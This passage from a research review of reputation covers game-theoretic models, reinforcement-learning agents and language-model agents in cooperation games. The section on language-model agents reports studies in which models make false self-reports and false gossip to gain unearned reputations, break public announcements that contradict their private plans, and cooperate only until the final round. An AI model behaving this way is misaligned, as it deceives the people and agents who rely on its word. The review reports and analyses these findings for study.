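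Fewer rules worked once agents had to learn. Even when the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost, learners failed to reach some of the fair and cooperative equilibria that the analysis had found. Stern judging was among the rules that worked almost as well with learning agents as in the analysis, but at lower benefit-to-cost ratios it too depended on enough agents being inclined to cooperate at the start.

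### Learning to judge as well as to act

Someone also has to apply the rule. In a harder version of their experiment, Anastassacos and colleagues removed the central authority and had a randomly chosen agent judge each encounter, with no reward for judging well. Without help, the agents learned to refuse everyone. Even when half the population were fixed reciprocators, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised this to 80%.

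In about three quarters of these cases, the learners settled on image scoring. Its usual weakness probably mattered less here, because half the agents would refuse defectors even if doing so damaged their own label. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) gave agents more guidance. According to Lin and colleagues, these agents learned to judge behaviour from the public sanctions others had imposed.

Other researchers make reputation part of the reward. In Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, an agent's reward is a weighted average of its payoff and its reputation, scaled so that a perfect reputation counts as much as the payoff from exploiting four cooperating neighbours. Agents with worse reputations than their neighbours also experiment more, which gives them chances to recover. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026),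 *Emergence of cooperation*, agents give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when those neighbours have good reputations. Cooperation then emerges if agents learn slowly and care enough about the future. Both designs promote cooperation, but neither tests whether agents can learn the value of a good reputation on their own.

Rewarding reputation can also backfire. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines LR2, a method that multiplies an agent's payoff by a number that rises with its reputation. This multiplies losses too, so an agent with a better reputation is penalized more when it is exploited. If an agent loses 0.1 by helping and gets nothing back, its penalty is the full 0.1 if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.05 if its reputation is neutral.

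Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, simultaneously learns how to judge others and how to act on those judgments. Each agent combines its neighbours' opinions with its own experience of a partner. In one test, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed strategies, seven that paid attention to reputation and two that helped everyone. COOPER cooperated at a high rate with the seven and slightly less with the two. Song and colleagues explain that it could profit from the two helpers' generosity, but that refusing them every time would have damaged its reputation with the rest.

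Groups of COOPER agents also learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, ended up defecting. Cooperation never emerged when COOPER lacked the part that learns from direct experience, and it fell considerably without gossip. The training also pulled each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours', so reward was not the only influence.

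The standards that emerged were not much like the leading eight. When all agents could gossip with each other, they tended to defect on partners they had recently cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected on. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding good conduct. The gains were smaller in a more complex game where agents moved around a grid collecting coins. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studies reputation in people, also in a game that unfolds over space and time.

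### Calculating the effect of a good deed

In Lin and colleagues' version of the donation game, a donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor. The learner watches the other agents, models how each one gives and rates, and uses these models to calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would change its total payoff.

For example, suppose that giving 0.10 more raises the learner's rating by 0.08. If the learner's score is the average of two ratings, the score rises by 0.04. If the next partner gives 0.9 more for each extra point of score, that partner gives 0.036 more, which is worth 0.108 to the learner when the benefit multiplier is 3. This is slightly more than the 0.10 the learner gave up, and every further partner who sees the rating adds to the gain. The method adds up these effects along every path, including those that pass through other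 agents' reputations.

In the main test, the learner chose how much to give and how to rate others. One of the other agents gave more when its own reputation was good, so the learner could profit by rating it highly. The method reached 99% of the full-cooperation reference payoff. LR2 and three standard methods learned policies that ignored the situation. LR2, for example, learned to give almost nothing to anyone in this test. These methods did fine in other populations, where the best policy was the same in every situation.

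The result fell to 79% when each pair met only once in each role, so that nobody could repay a favour directly. The learner still adjusted its giving to its partner's reputation, but gave everyone the same rating. This condition is the closest to pure indirect reciprocity, so the lower figure is more relevant to reputation among strangers.

Lin and colleagues also trained only one agent at a time, against others that never changed. Their method shows that a learner can do well in an established reputation system, but not that a group of such learners would create one. A learner can also succeed without always cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that used stern judging, the learner sometimes exploited partners in good standing.

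### Beliefs or labels?

Most of these agents respond to labels without representing what anyone believes. A Q-learner treats "good" as a situation in which certain actions have earned rewards, so a population can split over what the labels mean. COOPER goes a little further by estimating how its neighbours see it. Lin and colleagues' learner comes closest to the planners described earlier, because it predicts how others will judge each action and how they will respond to that judgment. But it models others as rating and giving in a fixed way. None of the observers in these studies tries to infer whether a good deed is sincere or meant to build a reputation.

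In a signalling game, a sender knows its type and chooses an action, and a receiver updates its belief about that type by Bayes' rule and responds. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested whether learning methods find the equilibria of such games. One of their games is a one-round version of Kreps and Wilson's model, in which a firm either fights or accommodates a rival, and the rival then stays or leaves.

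Suppose 10 of 100 firms are committed to fighting and 90 are strategic, and a rival that stays gains 1 against a strategic firm and loses 1 against a committed one. In equilibrium, strategic firms fight one time in nine. Ten strategic and ten committed firms then fight, so a rival that sees a fight is equally likely to face either type and is indifferent between staying and leaving. If strategic firms fight slightly more often, the rival does better to stay, and they no longer gain from fighting. If they fight slightly less often, the rival leaves, and they gain from fighting again. Agents that learn by moving toward whichever action currently does better can therefore keep cycling around the equilibrium.

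In this game, PPO and two standard gradient methods reached the equilibrium in none of 50 runs, even when they started close to it. Optimistic mirror ascent reached it in all 50, whether it started nearby or at random. This method adds a look-ahead step that in effect accounts for how the incentives will change. Delayed rewards make learning harder in the donation game, but they can't explain the failures here, because the firm gets its reward in the same round.

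All four methods did well in games with a single equilibrium in which each player would clearly lose by changing its action, including games where the types pool. In Kreps and Wilson's longer game, the types pool until the last few rounds, so learners might find the early rounds easier. But deterrence in the early rounds depends on what would happen in the later ones, which a one-round test leaves out.

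With four types instead of two, optimistic mirror ascent was again the only method to succeed, but the typical run from nearby starting points needed almost 10,000 steps instead of about 40. From random starting points, 18% of runs did not succeed within 12,000 steps.

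## Do language-model agents build reputations, and do they exploit them?

Language models start with an advantage over simple reinforcement learners because their training text contains a great deal about trust, gossip and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers therefore usually test them without further training. They give the model the rules of a game and a record of earlier play, then ask it to choose an action.

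### Ten generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a donation game. All 12 ran on the same model and started with 10 units. In each round, a donor chose how many units to give up, and the recipient received twice as many. No two agents met more than once. The donor could see what share of its units the recipient had given away in its last turn as donor, what share the recipient's partner in that turn had given away before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

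Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to give more, those on GPT-4o came to give less, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. The Claude result depended on how the group started. Cooperation grew in the three of five runs where first-generation donors gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, but not in the two where they gave 44% and 47%.

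Cooperation among the Claude agents was weaker when donors saw only one step of the record, so reputations seem to have mattered. But the rise over generations could also have come from each model drifting in its own direction as it rewrote the advice, whether or not generosity helped agents survive. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison condition without selection for this reason.

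In a second version, donors could also give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude groups became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became poorer. The threat of punishment may have been enough for the Claude groups, since agents rarely need to carry out a threat that works, as Milgrom and Roberts observed of price wars. But with so few runs, the Claude result could also be chance.

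### Giving when it pays

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models give only when a reputation for giving is worth having. In their main game, a donor who gave lost 1 unit and the recipient gained 5, and nine agents changed partners every round. In the versions with gossip, each recipient published a message about the donor, whose tone could range from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, self-interested players can sustain giving in this game only if there is gossip, the game has no known end, and the discount factor is at least 1/5. The table shows how often donors gave.

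| | No gossip, δ = 0.99 | Gossip, known end | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, δ = 0.5 | Gossip, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can giving be an equilibrium?* | *no* | *no* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
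| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |

Every game stopped after 36 rounds, but only the agents in the known-end version knew that it would.

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the last two as chat models. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini follow the theory closely. Qwen3 follows it less closely, and Kimi-K2 gives about half the time even when future payoffs count for almost nothing. GPT-4o Mini almost always gives once there is gossip, whether or not giving benefits it, so its generosity is poor evidence that it takes its reputation into account. Earlier studies had found that reasoning models cooperate less than others. These results suggest that their cooperation depends on whether it is in their interest. The averages are rough because each comes from five runs, and Qwen3's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

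To benefit from a good reputation, an agent also needs others to act on it. Zhu and colleagues added public reviews to the product game, in which a firm chooses high or low effort. Sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner chose high quality 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews, and buyers chose the customised product in 95% of purchases. Kimi-K2 sellers also chose high quality 99% of the time, but buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, and those sellers earned no more than they had without reviews.

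### False reports and hostile agents

Some of the gossip was false. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating just after the donor had refused. In another, Qwen3 condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had given.

In a further test, donors could also report on their own conduct. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always gave and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini nearly always did both. Qwen3 had given 69% of the time when only recipients reported, but now it never gave, and only 36% of its reports were true. Its written reasoning for one first-round refusal was that the recipient would contradict its claim to have given, but other agents might not know which of them to believe. Llama 4 Maverick gave 15% of the time and reported truthfully 15% of the time, which is what would happen if it always claimed to have given.

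These false reports are attempts to get a good reputation without earning it. They failed because every agent in the group ran on the same model, and when all nine refused, none of them received anything.

Zhu and colleagues also added hostile agents. One always refused to give and never gossiped, and the others gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking gossip against their own experience. But neither kind of attacker built a good reputation first and then exploited it, as a planner would.

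Words helped the agents agree on what a reputation meant. When recipients could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the instructions specified which was positive. Anastassacos and colleagues' reinforcement learners had the same difficulty with labels that lacked built-in meaning.

### A record without gossip

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found reputation much less effective. It tested six models in four dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. After each round there was an 80% chance of another round, in which the model met a new partner and could see that partner's last few actions. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 100, when everyone cooperates.

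| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 7 |
| New partners, with their past actions | 32 |
| New partners, with their past actions and those of their earlier partners | 23 |
| Same partner every round | 59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70 |
| Binding contracts | 80 |

In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can sustain full cooperation. The longer record should help, because it lets an observer distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one. Vallinder and Hughes's Claude agents did better with such a record. Here it seemed to do slight harm, but the difference is small compared with the variation in the results.

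Two other findings suggest that the models don't understand what a reputation is for. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with newcomers who had no record. A good record was still better than a bad one, since the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. And in the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

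Zhu and colleagues' agents may have done better because cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up, compared with twice in Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues' agents also gave more weight to future payoffs and received evaluations of the donor instead of a list of actions. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

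### Cooperating until the last round

In a game with a known end, the final move shows what a player does when its reputation can no longer affect its earnings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, with the length stated in the prompt. In the standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

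Across these games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, but it never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly all first rounds and in 57% of last rounds. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat until too few rounds remain for its reputation to be worth keeping. Gemini's written reasoning also fits this equilibrium, often mentioning trust and reputation until the ninth round, then switching to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

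However, Gemini's opponents had no beliefs for it to influence. Affonso tested the strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and ran each combination once. Suppose a player and tit-for-tat have cooperated for the first eight of ten rounds. The player gets 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating in round nine and defecting in round ten, but 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in both. Waiting until the last round to defect is therefore the best reply to an opponent that reciprocates, whatever that opponent believes.

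Gemini may also have learned the pattern from its training text, since defecting in the last round is the standard advice for this game. A researcher could test for reputation building by varying the chance that the partner is a reciprocator, as Andreoni and Miller did with people, or by varying whether later partners can see the record.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may have cooperated in 57% of last rounds because it values cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 59% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in the last round. The model may therefore have treated the last round like any other. Either way, a cooperative partner could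 rely on Claude to the end, whereas nine rounds of cooperation from Gemini would have given no warning of defection in the tenth.

### Promises, plans and actions

An agent can also gain trust by announcing what it will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action. Each agent then saw all the announcements and actions and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The table covers groups whose agents all ran on the same model. For each model, it shows one game in which the model often acted against its announcements and one in which it rarely did.

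| Model | Often broke its announcement | Rarely broke its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, splitting a restaurant bill | 15%, a joint project that rewards the lowest effort |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, one player must pay or all lose | 0%, the same joint project |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99%, going to a bar that is fun only if under half attend | 10%, fishing a lake that can collapse |

In more than 96% of the cases where GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick broke their announcements in the restaurant and bar games, their private plans already contained a different action from the one they announced. In the game where one player must pay, this was true of only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaks.

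Shi and colleagues warn against reading the plans as proof of intent. A plan is also text the model generated, and it may not reflect the process that produces the action. The instructions may also have encouraged the gap between what the agent said and what it did, by prompting it separately for each and showing it its plan again just before it chose. Because of that reminder, an agent that followed its plan had not necessarily held on to a hidden goal.

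Agents can also break their announcements without exploiting anyone. In the restaurant game, an expensive dish is worth 5 more to the agent that orders it, but it adds 6 to the bill, or 1.2 for each of the five diners. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents typically announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Llama agents broke their word about as often, but by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 on average.

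Some agents became more honest as their records grew. In the restaurant game, Claude agents all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs in at least 90% of cases throughout. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, or the reverse, about 90% of first-round announcements were false. By the fourth round all were true, and average trust had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Yet both models ordered the expensive dish throughout, so the reputation they earned was for honesty and not cooperation, and their payoffs never improved.

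A Llama agent placed among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the others, despite a public record. The gap lasted all ten rounds. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they then ordered the expensive one. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, made its results slightly worse. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where an agent that believes an announcement gives up less to the agent that made it.

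### How models judge others

Language models can also be the observers who assign reputations. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which a donor helps or refuses to help someone with a good or bad reputation. The models had to label the donor good or bad.

Nearly all the models rated helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad recipient as good but differed on refusing one, which places them somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and two other models leaned towards shunning. Judgments also varied with the setting and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

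Pires and colleagues then simulated people who adopt whichever strategy earns more while a given rule determines their reputations. When cooperation's benefit was five times its cost and everyone agreed on reputations, cooperation reached about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. The ranking changed when each observer kept a private opinion, with cooperation almost disappearing under Llama 3.3 70B's rule but remaining moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring.

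Telling a model to promote cooperation can therefore backfire. When Pires and colleagues instructed models to judge in whatever way would maximise cooperation, all the models they tried moved towards image scoring. Image scoring helps when opinions are private, but when reputations are shared, a rule that excuses donors for refusing bad recipients supports more cooperation.

### How much the instructions contribute

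In most of these experiments, the prompt gives the model a goal. Zhu and colleagues tell each agent that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that it should maximise its discounted reward. When gossip is allowed, they also tell the donor that the recipient will publish a permanent message, which may affect how others treat the donor later. An agent that gives under these instructions has shown that it can work out the value of a reputation when it is told both the goal and the means, but it might not look for that value on its own.

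The prompts in the main runs even explained how to find an equilibrium. Without the explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini still gave every time, but the rate of giving fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 58% for Llama 4 Maverick. Affonso's basic prompts come closer to testing a model's own inclination, because they give the rules and the history, then ask for a choice. He planned to vary the stated goal and the cover story but did not do so on a large scale.

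Familiar games may also make the models look more capable than they are. Tewolde and colleagues' agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because it appears so often in training text. Affonso gave the options neutral names, but this does little to disguise the game's payoffs. The experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues also used small groups of 5 to 12 agents, where a lie is easier to trace than among thousands of strangers.

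The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, and results for one model are a poor guide to the next. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone who has learned to trust an agent may have to reassess that trust when its developer replaces the underlying model, even if the agent keeps its name and record.

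## When does concern for reputation leave others worse off?

When a chain store has a reputation for fighting new competitors, a rival that stays out of its market gives up the profit it would have made there, and customers may miss the lower prices that competition would have brought. The store is known for behavior that harms the rivals who observe it, so they do worse the more effective its reputation is. The store gains in this case, but when both sides try to look tough, both can lose.

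### Contests between two tough reputations

Kreps and Wilson also study an incumbent that repeatedly faces the same rival and is unsure of the rival's payoffs. A strong rival gains from entering even if the incumbent fights, so it always enters. A weak rival loses from a fight but may enter to appear strong. If the incumbent and the rival are both weak, each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first.

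Suppose such a contest can last up to 100 days, and each side initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is strong. For each day of fighting, a weak incumbent loses 1 and a weak rival loses 0.5. If the rival gives in, the incumbent earns 1.5 on every remaining day. If the incumbent gives in, the rival earns 0.5 a day. By Kreps and Wilson's formulas, the rival gives in immediately 54% of the time, because the incumbent has more to gain from winning, relative to its losses from fighting, than the rival does. Otherwise they fight, and from then on a weak player on either side can expect to gain nothing overall, because its expected losses from fighting equal its expected gains from winning. A weak player may hold out for up to 90 days, after which only strong players would still be fighting.

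A weak incumbent expects about 80 from this contest. It would expect about 150 if it knew the rival was weak. A weak rival expects 0 in both cases, so its chance to look strong hurts the incumbent without helping the rival.

Such a contest happens only when both sides have a reputation worth protecting. If the incumbent instead faces a series of identical rivals who each play once, a weak first rival nearly always stays out.

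Bargaining can turn into a similar contest, as Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in 2000. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses a simple version of their model. If two players are dividing 100 and each demands 75, whoever gives in gets 25. Each player may be committed to never giving in. If both have the same reputation for being committed, a strategic player, meaning one who is free to give in, expects only 25, the same as from giving in at once. Two strategic players could have had 50 each, but they lose half of the total value by waiting.

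A player with a higher reputation does better. If one player is committed with probability 20% and the other with probability 10%, the second gives in immediately half the time. The first then expects a payoff of 50, and the second still expects 25.

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a player who has to maintain the same reputation in two negotiations. In the example here, a firm bargains with two unions over 100 each, with the same demands as before. The probability of being committed is 15% for the firm, 40% for the strong union and 10% for the weak one. The table compares two private negotiations with two public ones, using their formulas.

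| Expected payoff if strategic | Private negotiations | Public negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, from both | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Strong union | 56.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak union | 25.0 | 37.5 |

If the firm publicly gives in to one union, the other learns that it is strategic, so the firm has to give in there too. At first the strong union waits while the firm and the weak union try to outlast each other. Holding out delays both settlements, but only the weak union might give in during this time, so the firm is willing to hold out only if that union gives in twice as often as it would in a separate dispute. A weak union that still holds out then gains reputation quickly. The firm's reputation can keep pace only if the firm gives in at the very start a quarter of the time, which benefits both unions but helps the weak one most.

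In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, one player negotiates with two opponents, and making the negotiations public never helps that player. Publicity affects payoffs only if one of the opponents has the highest reputation of the three. It then hurts the stronger opponent but never the weaker one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this may help explain why small creditors can hold out for good terms when a government is negotiating with larger ones.

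### A good mechanic with no customers

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning agent treat people badly. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) show this with a mechanic who sees each customer only once. Half the cars need a new engine and the other half only a tune-up. Only the mechanic can tell which repair a car needs, and customers see only which repairs earlier customers got.

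Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −2, while staying away is worth 0. A good mechanic gets the same payoff as the customer. A bad one replaces the engine in every car. Customers initially think there is a 10% chance that the mechanic is bad.

If good mechanics always chose the right repair, they would replace half the engines, so each replacement would double the odds that the mechanic is bad. Successive replacements would raise the probability that the mechanic is bad from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. Hiring is worthwhile only if that probability is at most two thirds, so customers would stop hiring the mechanic after five replacements in a row. A single tune-up would prove that the mechanic is good.

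Now suppose a good mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the next car also needs a new one. Replacing the engine earns him 1 now and nothing afterwards. A tune-up loses him 2 now, but if customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he earns 1 from every later customer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tune-up is worth −2 + 9 = 7, so he chooses it even though the car needs a new engine.

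The customer can work out that a good mechanic would give her car a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either way, she would have an even chance of getting the wrong repair and would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't hire the mechanic.

Four replacements are now enough to end the business. The same reasoning applies to the customer who comes after three replacements, and so on back to the first customer. Nobody hires the mechanic, although he is probably good and would have chosen the right repair if later customers couldn't see his record. With these payoffs, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.75. If the initial chance of a bad mechanic were one in a million, it would take 21 replacements to drive customers away instead of five, but the same reasoning would still reach the first customer.

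In *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) drops the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Customers may then hire the mechanic occasionally, but a very patient good mechanic still earns almost nothing on average.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the conditions that make this possible. Customers can stay away, which prevents later customers from learning anything. Every action that would make the agent worth hiring sometimes produces a result that looks bad, such as a new engine. And the agent can avoid that result by doing something customers don't want. These conditions never all hold if observers see exactly what the agent does whenever they deal with it, as in the trust game. But if customers see only the repair and whether the car works afterward, the problem remains as long as the mechanic occasionally misdiagnoses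 a car.

A small chance of commitment to good conduct doesn't solve the problem either, although it was enough to protect a patient firm in Fudenberg and Levine's original model. With the payoffs above, customers will certainly hire if they think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs. Below that, hiring may collapse. When both kinds of commitment are rare, the honest kind has to be many times more likely than the bad kind to prevent this, and the required ratio grows without limit as both become rarer.

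### Advice that sounds suspect

The mechanic's customers can stay away, but concern for reputation can also make advice worthless to people who still ask for it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) studies an adviser who shares the interests of the person she advises but may look biased. Its examples include a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but fears looking soft on communism, and a financial adviser whose client suspects her of trying to get rid of surplus stock.

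Suppose the client thinks there is a 50% chance that the financial adviser is good. A good adviser's information about an asset is right 75% of the time, and a bad one always says "buy". If good advisers told the truth, "don't buy" would prove that the adviser is good. A "buy" recommendation would reduce the client's belief that the adviser is good to 20% if it turned out wrong. It would reduce that belief to 43% even if it turned out right, because bad advisers recommend every good asset, while good advisers would recommend only 75% of them.

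A good adviser who thinks the client should buy has to choose between helping him now and keeping his trust, because bad advisers also say "buy". In Morris's model, she cares about his trust only because she wants him to follow her good advice later. If later decisions matter enough, she can't be relied on to say "buy" when she should, and in equilibrium her first recommendation gives the client no information. A stronger wish to look good makes her advice less useful, because the more often good advisers avoid saying "buy", the less bad advisers gain by saying it, until both kinds give the same advice.

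Clients may still benefit from considering an adviser's record. When reputation matters only moderately, concern for it can lead bad advisers to give some honest advice, and it can also help clients learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of information. All information is certain to be lost only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones.

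The result also depends on which bias clients suspect. If bad advisers wanted clients to make the wrong choice each time, instead of always wanting them to buy, good advisers could tell the truth without harming their reputations. Good advisers would also be more likely to tell the truth if they valued honesty for its own sake.

Advisers may distort their advice to look clever as well as to look unbiased. Wolitzky describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990) in which some financial advisers have better information than others. If everyone expects one asset to be the better buy, an adviser who recommends it looks better informed, so an adviser whose own information favours the other asset has a reason to withhold that information.

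### More honest people, but not always more cooperation

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, find that whether a larger share of honest agents helps depends on what people expect of each other. In their model, everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma twice, first as a newcomer with an older partner and then as the older partner of a newcomer. A newcomer who defects on a cooperating partner gets a stigma, which only the next partner sees. Honest agents cooperate unless their partner has a stigma. Strategic agents always defect in their second game, but may cooperate in the first to avoid the stigma.

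Suppose 60% of agents are honest. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives 3, so a strategic newcomer gains 2 by defecting on an honest partner instead of cooperating. If she cooperates, she keeps a clear record and can later get 3 by defecting on a newcomer who cooperates with her. If only honest newcomers cooperate with partners who have clear records, her record is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 she gains by defecting now, so she defects. If all newcomers cooperate with such partners, her record is worth 3, so she cooperates. Both outcomes are equilibria, and an honest majority does not determine which one occurs.

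Between them lies a third equilibrium, in which only some strategic newcomers cooperate.

| Honest agents | Strategic newcomers who cooperate in the third equilibrium | All newcomers who cooperate in it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 75% |
| 60% | 24% | 70% |
| 65% | 6% | 67% |

The percentages are for newcomers whose partner has a clear record. In this equilibrium, overall cooperation is lower when the share of honest agents is larger. But the equilibrium is unstable. If people expect slightly more strategic newcomers to cooperate than the table shows, cooperation spreads until they all cooperate. If people expect slightly fewer, it falls until none do.

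The middle column is therefore a tipping point. When 55% of agents are honest, full cooperation can take hold only if people expect more than 45% of strategic newcomers to cooperate. When 65% are honest, that threshold falls to 6%. Li and Lukyanov warn against concluding that honesty is harmful, because more honest agents make full cooperation easier to reach. But if people still expect strategic newcomers to defect, those newcomers will keep defecting even when almost two thirds of the population is honest.

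### What makes a reputation useful to others

A concern for reputation is most likely to help observers when the action that impresses them is also good for them. Wolitzky contrasts the mechanic with an employee in a model by Bengt Holmström (1982). Nobody knows how able she is, and her output depends on ability, effort and luck. Employers pay her what they expect her to produce, so she works harder to look more able. They allow for the extra effort when they judge her ability, but they still benefit from it.

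If the mechanic could visibly give customers money, he could also impress them in a way that helps them. In the example, a gift of more than 0.5 would make a visit worthwhile even if it always ended in a tune-up. Ely and colleagues show that such a gift can solve the problem, because a mechanic who replaces every engine never offers one.

Observers must also have something left to learn. In Holmström's model, if employers learn as much about ability from each year's output as they knew at the start, they give the first year's output a weight of one half in their estimate. After nine years, they give each year's output a weight of only one tenth, so the employee has less reason to work hard.

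Wolitzky describes a related model by Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in which a competent firm works hard to distinguish itself from firms that can't. If a firm's type never changes, customers eventually become so sure that a firm is competent that one bad result hardly matters. The firm would then stop working hard, and because customers foresee this, the incentive disappears from the start in the equilibria Mailath and Samuelson study. But if an incompetent firm may replace the competent one without customers noticing, customers have to keep watching results, which can give the competent firm a lasting reason to work hard if effort is cheap enough.

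One-time customers have little reason to risk a bad repair to learn whether a mechanic is good, since only later customers would benefit. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses from concern for reputation can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. The information also has to last until someone can use it. Li and Lukyanov find that if every stigma disappears before the next game, all strategic newcomers defect.

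An action that pleases the observer may harm other people. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to an emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms with high failure rates also attracted less business. An inspector who wants a good reputation with drivers therefore has a reason to pass cars that pollute too much.

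## Is it deception to keep up a reputation for a type one does not have?

A weak incumbent that starts a price war to look strong isn't lying, because lying requires a statement and a price cut isn't one. The language models that announced one action while privately planning another came closer to lying. But people can deceive without saying anything. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions Kant's example of someone who tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as if leaving on holiday. Whether the incumbent deceives its rivals depends on what they end up believing and what we compare that belief with.

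### Rival definitions

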